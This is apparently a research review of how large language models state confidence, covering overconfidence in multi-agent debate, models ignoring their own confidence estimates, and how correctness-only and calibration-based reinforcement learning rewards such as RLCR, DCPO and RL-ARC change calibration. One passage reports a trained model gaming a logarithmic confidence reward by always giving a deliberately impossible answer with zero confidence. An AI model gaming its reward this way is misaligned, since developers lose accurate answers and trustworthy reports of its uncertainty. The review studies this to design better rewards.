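### Inflated confidence between agents

When agents debate a question and report their confidence, it often rises whether or not they are right. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that confidence rose by about 10.5 points, to near 90%, in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that Mistral's Ministral model had an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 during debates on hard arithmetic problems, but an accuracy of 14.4%.

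These results show that a receiving agent would need to discount the numbers heavily, but not that the numbers themselves mislead it. In *The Cost of Consensus*, the prompt listed the most confident agent's answer first, but agents tended to adopt the majority's answer. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and in 577 cases the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence.

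*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that agents may ignore each other's confidence or respond to it badly even when it is calibrated, so the paper trains them to use confidence figures as well as state them. Researchers can isolate the effect of these figures by changing them while keeping the agents' answers the same. A test of the multi-agent system MASCAL did something similar by replacing its confidence figures with random ones.

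### Models that don't act on their own confidence

A model may also fail to act on its own stated confidence. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro difficult four-option science questions and told them the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best policy was always to refuse. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When guessing was worth more than refusing, they still refused a few questions.

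In one response, a model's decision was inconsistent with its own confidence estimate. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so the model should have answered if its chance of being right was above 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. It gave a confidence of 95%, which implies an expected gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.55 points, but concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain.

The models could do the arithmetic. They used expected values in 95 of 100 sampled responses when the same choice concerned a prize hidden in one of four boxes, compared with 4 of 100 for the science questions. These models date from 2024, but newer ones also answered too often in the test by Kalai and colleagues.

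Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found similar inconsistencies in seven models. They asked each model for the probability of a future event and then offered it a bet at a prediction market's odds. If a model puts the chance at 80% and the market puts it at 60%, the model should bet that the event will happen. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate at most 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini bet on the wrong side more often than not. A model might reasonably move its estimate closer to the market's odds after seeing them, and so bet less, but that would not explain betting on the opposite side.

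In one test, models could use a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. They generally searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and almost absent for some models. In another test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended ones they doubted.

Better calibration only weakly predicted more consistent behaviour. The average correlation across the tests was 0.17, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate. One possible reason is that the researchers asked for the confidence and the action separately, and the prompt for the action may have changed the model's estimate. Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' decisions to accept coding contracts closely followed their stated chances of success. A developer therefore can't know whether a model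 will act on its stated confidence without testing it on the task.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* proposes splitting the task into three steps, in which the model solves the problem, then estimates its confidence, then decides whether answering is worthwhile. This improved the models' decisions, especially when errors were heavily penalized. A developer could also leave the last step to an ordinary program that compares the stated confidence with a threshold. The program would apply the rule consistently, but if the model overstated its confidence, the program would still accept answers it should reject.

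## Does reinforcement learning on correct answers alone reduce overconfidence?

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers often lowers a model's calibration error, but mostly because the model gets more answers right. In most published tests, the model's confidence stayed about as high as before or rose. The training helped models tell their right answers from their wrong ones in some studies but not in others.

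### A reward that doesn't depend on confidence

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Under correctness-only RL, it earns 0.6 points on average, whether the model states 50%, 60% or 99% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating something other than its true chance of being right. This penalty is always zero when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward also subtracted a Brier score, stating 99% instead of 60% would lower the expected reward by (0.99 − 0.6)², or about 0.15 points.

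The reward therefore doesn't favour exaggeration, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in it lowers confidence in wrong answers either. Tan and colleagues ranked several rewards by how heavily they penalise overstatement, with the correctness-only reward at the low end. In their experiments, rewards with lighter penalties tended to produce more overconfident models.

Rewarding only correct answers discourages abstaining, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do. Suppose a model trained with GRPO gives 32 responses to a question and only one, a lucky guess, is correct. That guess scores about +5.6 relative to the group, and every other response scores about −0.2, including any abstentions.

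### How training makes a model surer

Next-word probabilities are a different case, because the reward does depend on them. Suppose a model has to say whether an answer is correct, the answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model says "Yes" with probability *q*. If a right judgement earns 1 and a wrong one 0, its expected reward is

0.6 × *q* + 0.4 × (1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2 × *q*

The expected reward is highest when the model always answers "Yes" (*q* = 1), so training pushes the probability of "Yes" from 60% towards 100%. The logarithmic score used in pretraining would be best at 60%.

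Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B after training it with GRPO on seven tasks and on judging its own answers. On trivia questions, the model's confidence was close to zero where its accuracy was low and jumped to nearly 1 where accuracy passed about 50%, the point above which "Yes" is more likely to be the right judgment. The original model, which had already been trained with GRPO, made a similar jump at a different point.

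Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, extend the argument to whole responses. Any policy that puts all its probability on correct responses earns the full correctness reward, so their claim that the best policy puts it all on a single correct response is too strong. A model that is certain of correct responses isn't overconfident on those questions. As they also argue, it becomes overconfident when that certainty carries over to new questions that it gets wrong.

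The reinforcement learning algorithm can also add overconfidence. In an experiment with random outcomes whose true probabilities were known, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO drove a model's predictions to the highest or lowest value allowed, with an ECE of 0.24. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards brought the ECE below 0.01, and two other algorithms did equally well. The experiment tested predicted probabilities, so it doesn't show the effect of rewarding correct answers.

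### Rising confidence in Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, with extended reasoning mode switched off. They measured confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training.

To isolate overconfidence, they use the positive calibration error, or PCE. It has the same formula as ECE but counts only the groups of answers in which average confidence exceeds accuracy:

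PCE = sum over overconfident groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (average confidence − share right)

The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence, in separate runs.

| | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after training | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
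| Stated confidence, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The paper's main evidence of worsening is the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362, which applies only to token probability. The 0.362 is also inconsistent with the definition above, because PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE and so can't exceed it, but ECE here is 0.248. The researchers may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident groups instead of by all answers. If so, the rise in PCE would mean that the overconfident answers became more overconfident, while the error over all answers fell.

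Both errors fell for stated confidence. Nearly all of the error was overconfidence, so adding ECE to accuracy roughly estimates the average percentage the model stated, which rose from about 90% to about 95%. Accuracy rose by 11 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed even though the model became more confident. But the AUROC fell almost to chance, so the stated percentages became less useful for finding wrong answers.

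### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. When a model answers the same question several times, its more confident responses tend to be right more often. An update that makes right responses more likely therefore makes confident ones more likely too. If the model is overconfident, calibration requires the opposite change. They prove that the two changes conflict under these assumptions, and argue that this is why combining both goals in one reward, as the RLCR method does, can reduce accuracy.

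Their remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker get the usual 1-or-0 reward. The confidence tokens get a separate reward, equal to minus the distance between the stated confidence and a target:

target = *λ* × (share of the group's responses that are right) + (1 − *λ*) × (1 if this response is right, otherwise 0)

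Suppose four of eight responses are right and *λ* is 0.5. The target is 0.75 for a right response and 0.25 for a wrong one. A wrong response that states 95% earns −0.70, while one that states 30% earns −0.05.

With DCPO, Qwen3-8B reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128 for stated confidence. When the researchers kept the new target but stopped separating the two sets of tokens, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

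However, Tan and colleagues note that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that 60% of the responses to a question are right, *λ* is 0.5, and the model can't tell which responses are right. The targets are 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 80% gives an average distance of 0.20 from the target, while stating the true rate of 60% gives 0.24, so the reward still favours some overstatement.

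### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Southern California compared correctness-only RL with supervised fine-tuning in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 common-sense questions and, separately, on 500 prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. They measured confidence as the probability of the decision token, such as "B" or "Safe". The table gives accuracy and ECE for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The last two tests were not part of the training.

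| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Correctness-only RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| XSTest | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

Across three models and four tests, RL was on average 3% more accurate than supervised fine-tuning. It also lowered the ECE in all 12 cases, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this largely to better accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy and ECE add up to about 97% for the original model and 99% after RL, so average confidence did not fall.

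Two further experiments suggest why. In the first, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. Depending on the model and dataset, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in between 95% and almost 100% of responses, whether or not it was right. RL therefore had almost no uncertain decisions to reinforce. Even if there had been more, the 1-or-0 reward would not have favored them.

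The second experiment replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token evidently repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, without the model reassessing it. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

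This also makes the comparison with supervised fine-tuning less even. The fine-tuned models answered without reasoning, so their decision token had to reflect their uncertainty about the question itself. Training also applied the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, directly to that token. The experiment doesn't separate how much of the better calibration came from the training and how much came from leaving out the reasoning.

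The researchers' fix leaves the decision token out of the RL update. A separate term trains it towards certainty when the answer is right and towards equal probabilities for all the options when the answer is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this cut the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.148 to 0.106 but lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points.

Xie and colleagues, a different team at Amazon, got a similar calibration result on their seven tasks. GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.135, which they also attribute to higher accuracy, and barely changed the AUROC (0.806 to 0.809). Supervised fine-tuning cut the ECE to 0.034 and raised the AUROC to 0.879. It was also more accurate than RL in their tests (82.0% against 80.6%), so better calibration doesn't always mean lower accuracy.

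### Better discrimination after the reasoning

Correctness-only RL can make token probabilities more informative, depending on when they are measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and measured how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. RL made this signal worse when it was measured before the model began to reason. Its average AUROC for predicting which problems the model would solve fell from 0.594 to 0.320, so the model tended to be surer about the problems it would fail.

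Once the reasoning was complete, the RL model's confidence helped identify better solutions. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, then repeated the vote using only the most confident 10% of solutions. This filter raised the RL model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. It made almost no difference to the original model (46.2% and 46.4%), and it lowered the accuracy of a version with supervised fine-tuning from 59.8% to 54.4%. These results don't show whether the RL model's confidence matched its true chance of being right.

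### What happens to stated percentages

When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 while accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model had become more confident, which worsened its calibration where accuracy didn't also improve.

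The trained model was probably stating 100% confidence nearly every time. A model with 63% accuracy that stated 100% on every answer would have an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which are exactly the scores that Damani and colleagues report for HotpotQA. The trained model's average scores over the other six datasets also match those of a model that always states 100%.

The main evidence on the other side is *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It compares six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. On trivia questions, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129. R1-Distill, a version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by its R1 model, had an ECE of 0.042.

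That improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, not from RL on R1-Distill itself. Another of the models, Skywork-OR1, is R1-Distill with correctness-based RL added, so comparing the two isolates the effect of RL. On trivia questions, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.052 and AUROC from 0.782 to 0.795. On a second set of factual questions, ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.219 and AUROC from 0.749 to 0.759. Calibration was slightly worse after RL and discrimination slightly better, but with 1,000 questions per set, these differences could be due to chance.

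Reasoning models' calibration also depends on the test. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that the models were generally overconfident. They were well calibrated on two older benchmarks but poorly calibrated on three others, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found clearer benefits from RL on harder problems. They tested Skywork-OR1 and DeepCoder, which adds RL on programming tasks to a 14-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill. The table shows how accuracy and ECE changed from each R1-Distill model to its RL version, in percentage points.

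| Test | DeepCoder: accuracy | DeepCoder: ECE | Skywork-OR1: accuracy | Skywork-OR1: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | +11.0 | −12.0 | −14.4 | −5.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +2.1 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −4.3 |
| SuperGPQA (science) | +0.7 | −0.8 | +2.3 | −5.4 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | +4.0 | −4.3 | +11.4 | −7.8 |

DeepCoder's ECE fell by almost exactly as much as its accuracy rose, so its average confidence probably hardly changed. Skywork-OR1's ECE, however, fell by more than accuracy can explain on both science tests, so its stated confidence must have become more realistic. Its AIME result also suggests this, but a 14-point loss of accuracy is odd for a model trained on mathematics, so the science tests are better evidence. The AUROC rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell slightly in the other two.

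### Fewer admissions of ignorance

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that reports of progress from correctness-based training often leave out its costs, including that models answer questions they would previously have declined. They show this using factual questions from the study by Zeng and colleagues, and the two papers share two authors. They calculate accuracy and ECE only on questions that every model of the same size attempted.

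| Model | Questions declined | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill, 14B | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| The same with RL (DeepCoder) | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill, 32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| The same with RL (Skywork-OR1) | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

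Zeng and colleagues found that the extra attempts were rarely correct. DeepCoder and Skywork-OR1 correctly answered about 3% of the questions that the Instruct models had declined, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 11%.

In the two Qwen families, however, almost all of the drop in abstentions appears before RL, in the models with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that such costs are not unique to RL. The R1-Distill models also started from base models, so they may never have had the general training that taught the Instruct versions to decline. For DeepSeek, abstentions fell while calibration improved, but R1 differs from V3 in more than RL, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RL. The incentive to guess is real, but this control is weak evidence that RL caused the drop in abstentions.

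### Does the choice of measure explain the disagreement?

Reinforcement learning on correct answers alone reduces overconfidence only partly. For token probabilities, the results on calibration are fairly consistent. ECE fell in the studies by Ma et al., Yaldiz et al. and Xie et al., but confidence remained too high. The results on discrimination differ, but the studies measured it on different tokens and at different stages of the reasoning.

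The results for stated percentages still conflict. AUROC fell to chance or close to it in the experiments by Damani et al. and Ma et al., but mostly held steady or improved in those by Zeng et al. and Yoon et al.

The starting model may matter more than the measure. The first two teams began with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that didn't reason at length. DeepCoder and Skywork-OR1 began as larger models that had already learned to consider alternatives and backtrack. This kind of reasoning seems to help a model judge its answers. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and backtracking from R1-Distill's reasoning before asking for its confidence, its ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Models without reasoning training also became better calibrated when given three examples of such reasoning to imitate.

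RL on correct answers might therefore preserve or improve how informative stated confidence is in models that already check their work, and reduce it in models that don't. None of these studies tested this directly. A direct test would need to give both kinds of model the same training and ask for their confidence in the same way.

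## What happens when the reward also scores the stated confidence?

A reward that scores stated confidence as well as correctness reduces overconfidence much more than one that scores correctness alone. Most of the improvement comes from models stating lower percentages overall, but they usually also get better at giving their right answers higher percentages than their wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, the percentages they state after training can be too low as well as too high.

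The main example is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in July 2025. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, discusses what could be wrong with the answer, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary correctness reward, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score.

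### Why honest confidence earns the most

Under this formula, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

*p* × (2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The squared term at the end lowers the average reward unless *q* equals *p*, so the best confidence to state is the true chance, which gives an average reward of *p*². If *p* is 0.6, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 95% gives 0.36 − 0.35², or 0.2375. Stating 25% also gives 0.2375, because the formula penalises understatement and overstatement equally.

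The model also has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%, and the model states those chances as its confidence, it earns an average reward of 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing.

This works only if the reward for a correct answer is large enough. If a right answer added half a point instead of one, an honest answer would earn *p*² − *p* ÷ 2, which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The model would then earn more on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness term altogether, their model learned to do this.

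Even at full weight, the formula gives more reward for the same improvement when accuracy is already high. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With a correctness-only reward, both improvements add 0.10. RLCR may therefore push a model less to improve on its hardest questions, although Damani and colleagues did not test this.

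### How a logarithmic penalty can fail

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier score, a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1, which is 0. It earns a higher average reward than the honest answer until the honest answer's chance of being right reaches about 65%.

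A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but can't remove it. A deliberate error will still score higher on average than an answer with a small enough chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a guessing game. Qwen2.5-7B was given up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which could never be right, with zero confidence. After training with the logarithmic penalty, the model gave this answer almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

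The same failure did not occur in training on HotpotQA, the set of multi-step factual questions. The logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than the Brier version's 62.1% and 0.03. The guessing game was designed to make the failure likely, since most predictions were very uncertain and the prompt offered an easy way out.

### Earlier confidence rewards

A developer can also prevent deliberate errors by training the confidence without changing the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) did this a few months before RLCR. The model first answered a trivia question, and a separate step then generated a confidence from 0 to 10. Only the second step received a reward, which was a logarithmic score with a cap on the penalty.

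Llama-3-8B's ECE on these questions fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A small classifier that used the model's internal activity as input had a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817). On medical exam questions not used in training, the model's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, its ECE hardly changed, but its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

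Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had earlier combined reinforcement learning with written explanations of doubt in *SaySelf*. They sampled several lines of reasoning for each question and had a language model summarise where these disagreed. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the *SaySelf* model to write such summaries, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward that penalised confident errors. RLCR also has the model discuss its doubts, but trains the reasoning, answer and confidence together.

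### RLCR against a separate classifier

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering normally requires two particular paragraphs, and they removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the step that *Uncalibrated Reasoning* linked to extreme predictions. A second set of runs used 15,000 math problems.

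One alternative was RL that rewarded only correctness. Another kept the model trained that way and added a second model, with 7 billion parameters, trained to predict whether each of the first model's answers was right. The familiar HotpotQA test included all the necessary paragraphs, and the unfamiliar questions came from five or six other datasets.

| Training | Familiar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
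|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

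On familiar questions, RLCR reduced accuracy by almost nothing and was about as well calibrated as the classifier. In mathematics, the classifier was much better at spotting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR matched the classifier on this measure when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 detailed discussions of possible errors, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions then fell to 43.8%. The model had often found the right answer while reasoning and then written an unrelated number. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

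RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar questions, and it needs only one model. MIT EECS's announcement of the work, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%, which matches the fall from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions, the error fell by about half.

RLCR models also write more than correctness-only models, but most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its discussion of doubts, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to discuss its doubts, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

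The model's discussion of its uncertainty can also identify the wrong problem. In one mathematics example, the RLCR model had to count the different films that five friends had watched. It counted some shared films more than once and answered 71 instead of 63. It stated 60% confidence, but its discussion attributed the uncertainty to the wording of the question and didn't mention the counting error.

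### Too much confidence and too little

When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the correctness-only model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence. This is the improvement the reward should produce, but results differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. The table shows the results of the HotpotQA-trained models on each of the six unfamiliar datasets.

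| Questions | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

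RLCR helped most where accuracy was low. It didn't change the ECE on GSM8K and made it much worse on CommonsenseQA. Since 91.3% of the CommonsenseQA answers were right, overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the 0.30 ECE, so the model was mainly underconfident there. By the same reasoning, it was still mainly overconfident on SimpleQA.

The correctness-only model did well on CommonsenseQA only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything and the test was easy. RLCR's stated confidence varied more with the question, but not enough to match accuracies that ranged from 12% to 91%.

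The RLCR model also remained too confident in competing answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. The total should not exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA but above 100% on unfamiliar questions, where the correctness-only model's total was even higher.

### What the reward changes inside the model

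Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tested the same reward as RLCR, which is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions with GRPO.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 86.9% | 40.3% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.523 | 0.045 |
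| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |

The overconfidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy, is a more dependable measure here than ECE. By the usual formula, ECE can never be smaller than this gap, so the untrained model's ECE can't be 0.383 if its gap was 0.523. The trained model's ECE also ranges from 0.033 to 0.211 across the paper's other tests. The fall in overconfidence is still too large to doubt. The model stated more than 70% confidence in 88.6% of its wrong answers before training and in 3.9% afterwards.

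Guo and colleagues then examined what had changed inside the model by reading each layer's activity as if it were the final output, to see which confidence digit it would produce. Before training, the last layers gave high digits for both right and wrong answers, but after training they gave low digits for many of the wrong ones.

Training changed the model's next-word probabilities much more at the confidence digit than at a typical word of the reasoning, but it left the overall pattern of internal activity at that digit almost the same in every layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the original model already held a weak signal of whether its answer was right, and that training taught it to express this signal in the number. This fits the evidence from Kumaran and colleagues that Gemma 3 27B holds information about its confidence before it writes a rating.

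The signal does not seem to be stored at the digit. Replacing the model's internal activity at that position barely changed the output, while replacing it at random points in the reasoning changed it more. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive because they altered one position at a time.

For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to insert a warning marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure. This copy's weights changed about as much as the first copy's, but the activity in its later layers changed much more. Reporting a confidence at the end may therefore be easier to learn, because the model can use a signal it already has.

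The trained model's stated confidence was also useful for deciding when to search for evidence. The untrained model, given the same prompt, stated such high confidence that it triggered a search on only 13% of questions, and it answered 21.8% correctly. The trained model triggered a search on 48% and answered 41.6% correctly. A system that searched every time answered 28.4% correctly. The trained model may also have been better at answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better decisions about searching.

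### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RLCR scores only the confidence in the final answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a second number, its confidence that the reasoning is sound. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

- For a right answer, the penalty is a weight times the squared difference between the two confidences.
- For a wrong answer, it is another weight times the square of the confidence in the reasoning.

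The researchers trained three models on mathematics and compared their method with RLCR and with RL that rewarded only correctness. The unfamiliar questions covered general reasoning, science and factual knowledge.

| Model and reward | Mathematics accuracy | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 56.9% | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
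| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 66.6% | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B (R1-Distill), correctness only | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama-8B (R1-Distill), RLCR | 52.1% | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Llama-8B (R1-Distill), RL-ARC | 56.7% | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

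These runs confirm that RLCR greatly improves calibration, but also show that it can reduce accuracy. Accuracy in mathematics fell by about two points for Qwen2.5-7B and more than seven for Llama-8B. RL-ARC recovered much of that loss and lowered the ECE further, but it raised the AUROC on unfamiliar questions for only one of the three models.

Lee and Lee tested the two penalties separately on Qwen2.5-7B. The penalty for wrong answers lowered the ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, while the AUROC went from 0.54 to 0.53. The penalty for right answers left the ECE at about 0.21 and raised the AUROC to 0.55. The better calibration therefore came from lower stated confidence, with almost no improvement in ranking right answers above wrong ones.

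The combined reward also encourages the model to understate its confidence somewhat. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and both weights are 0.5, the average reward is highest when the model states about 32% confidence in its reasoning and 54% in its answer. The penalty for wrong answers lowers the first number, and the penalty for disagreement between the two then lowers the second. This may help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, but it would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

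### Better discrimination or just lower numbers?

A model could achieve much of this improvement without learning which of its answers are more likely to be right. If it stated its overall accuracy *a* as its confidence every time, its Brier score would be *a* × (1 − *a*). A lower score requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence, on average, in correct answers than in wrong ones.

The table applies this test to the published results. The "without" column refers to the untrained model for Guo and colleagues' Llama model and to correctness-only RL for the others.

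| Model and questions | Brier score without confidence reward | At constant confidence | With confidence reward | AUROC without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50, 0.80 |
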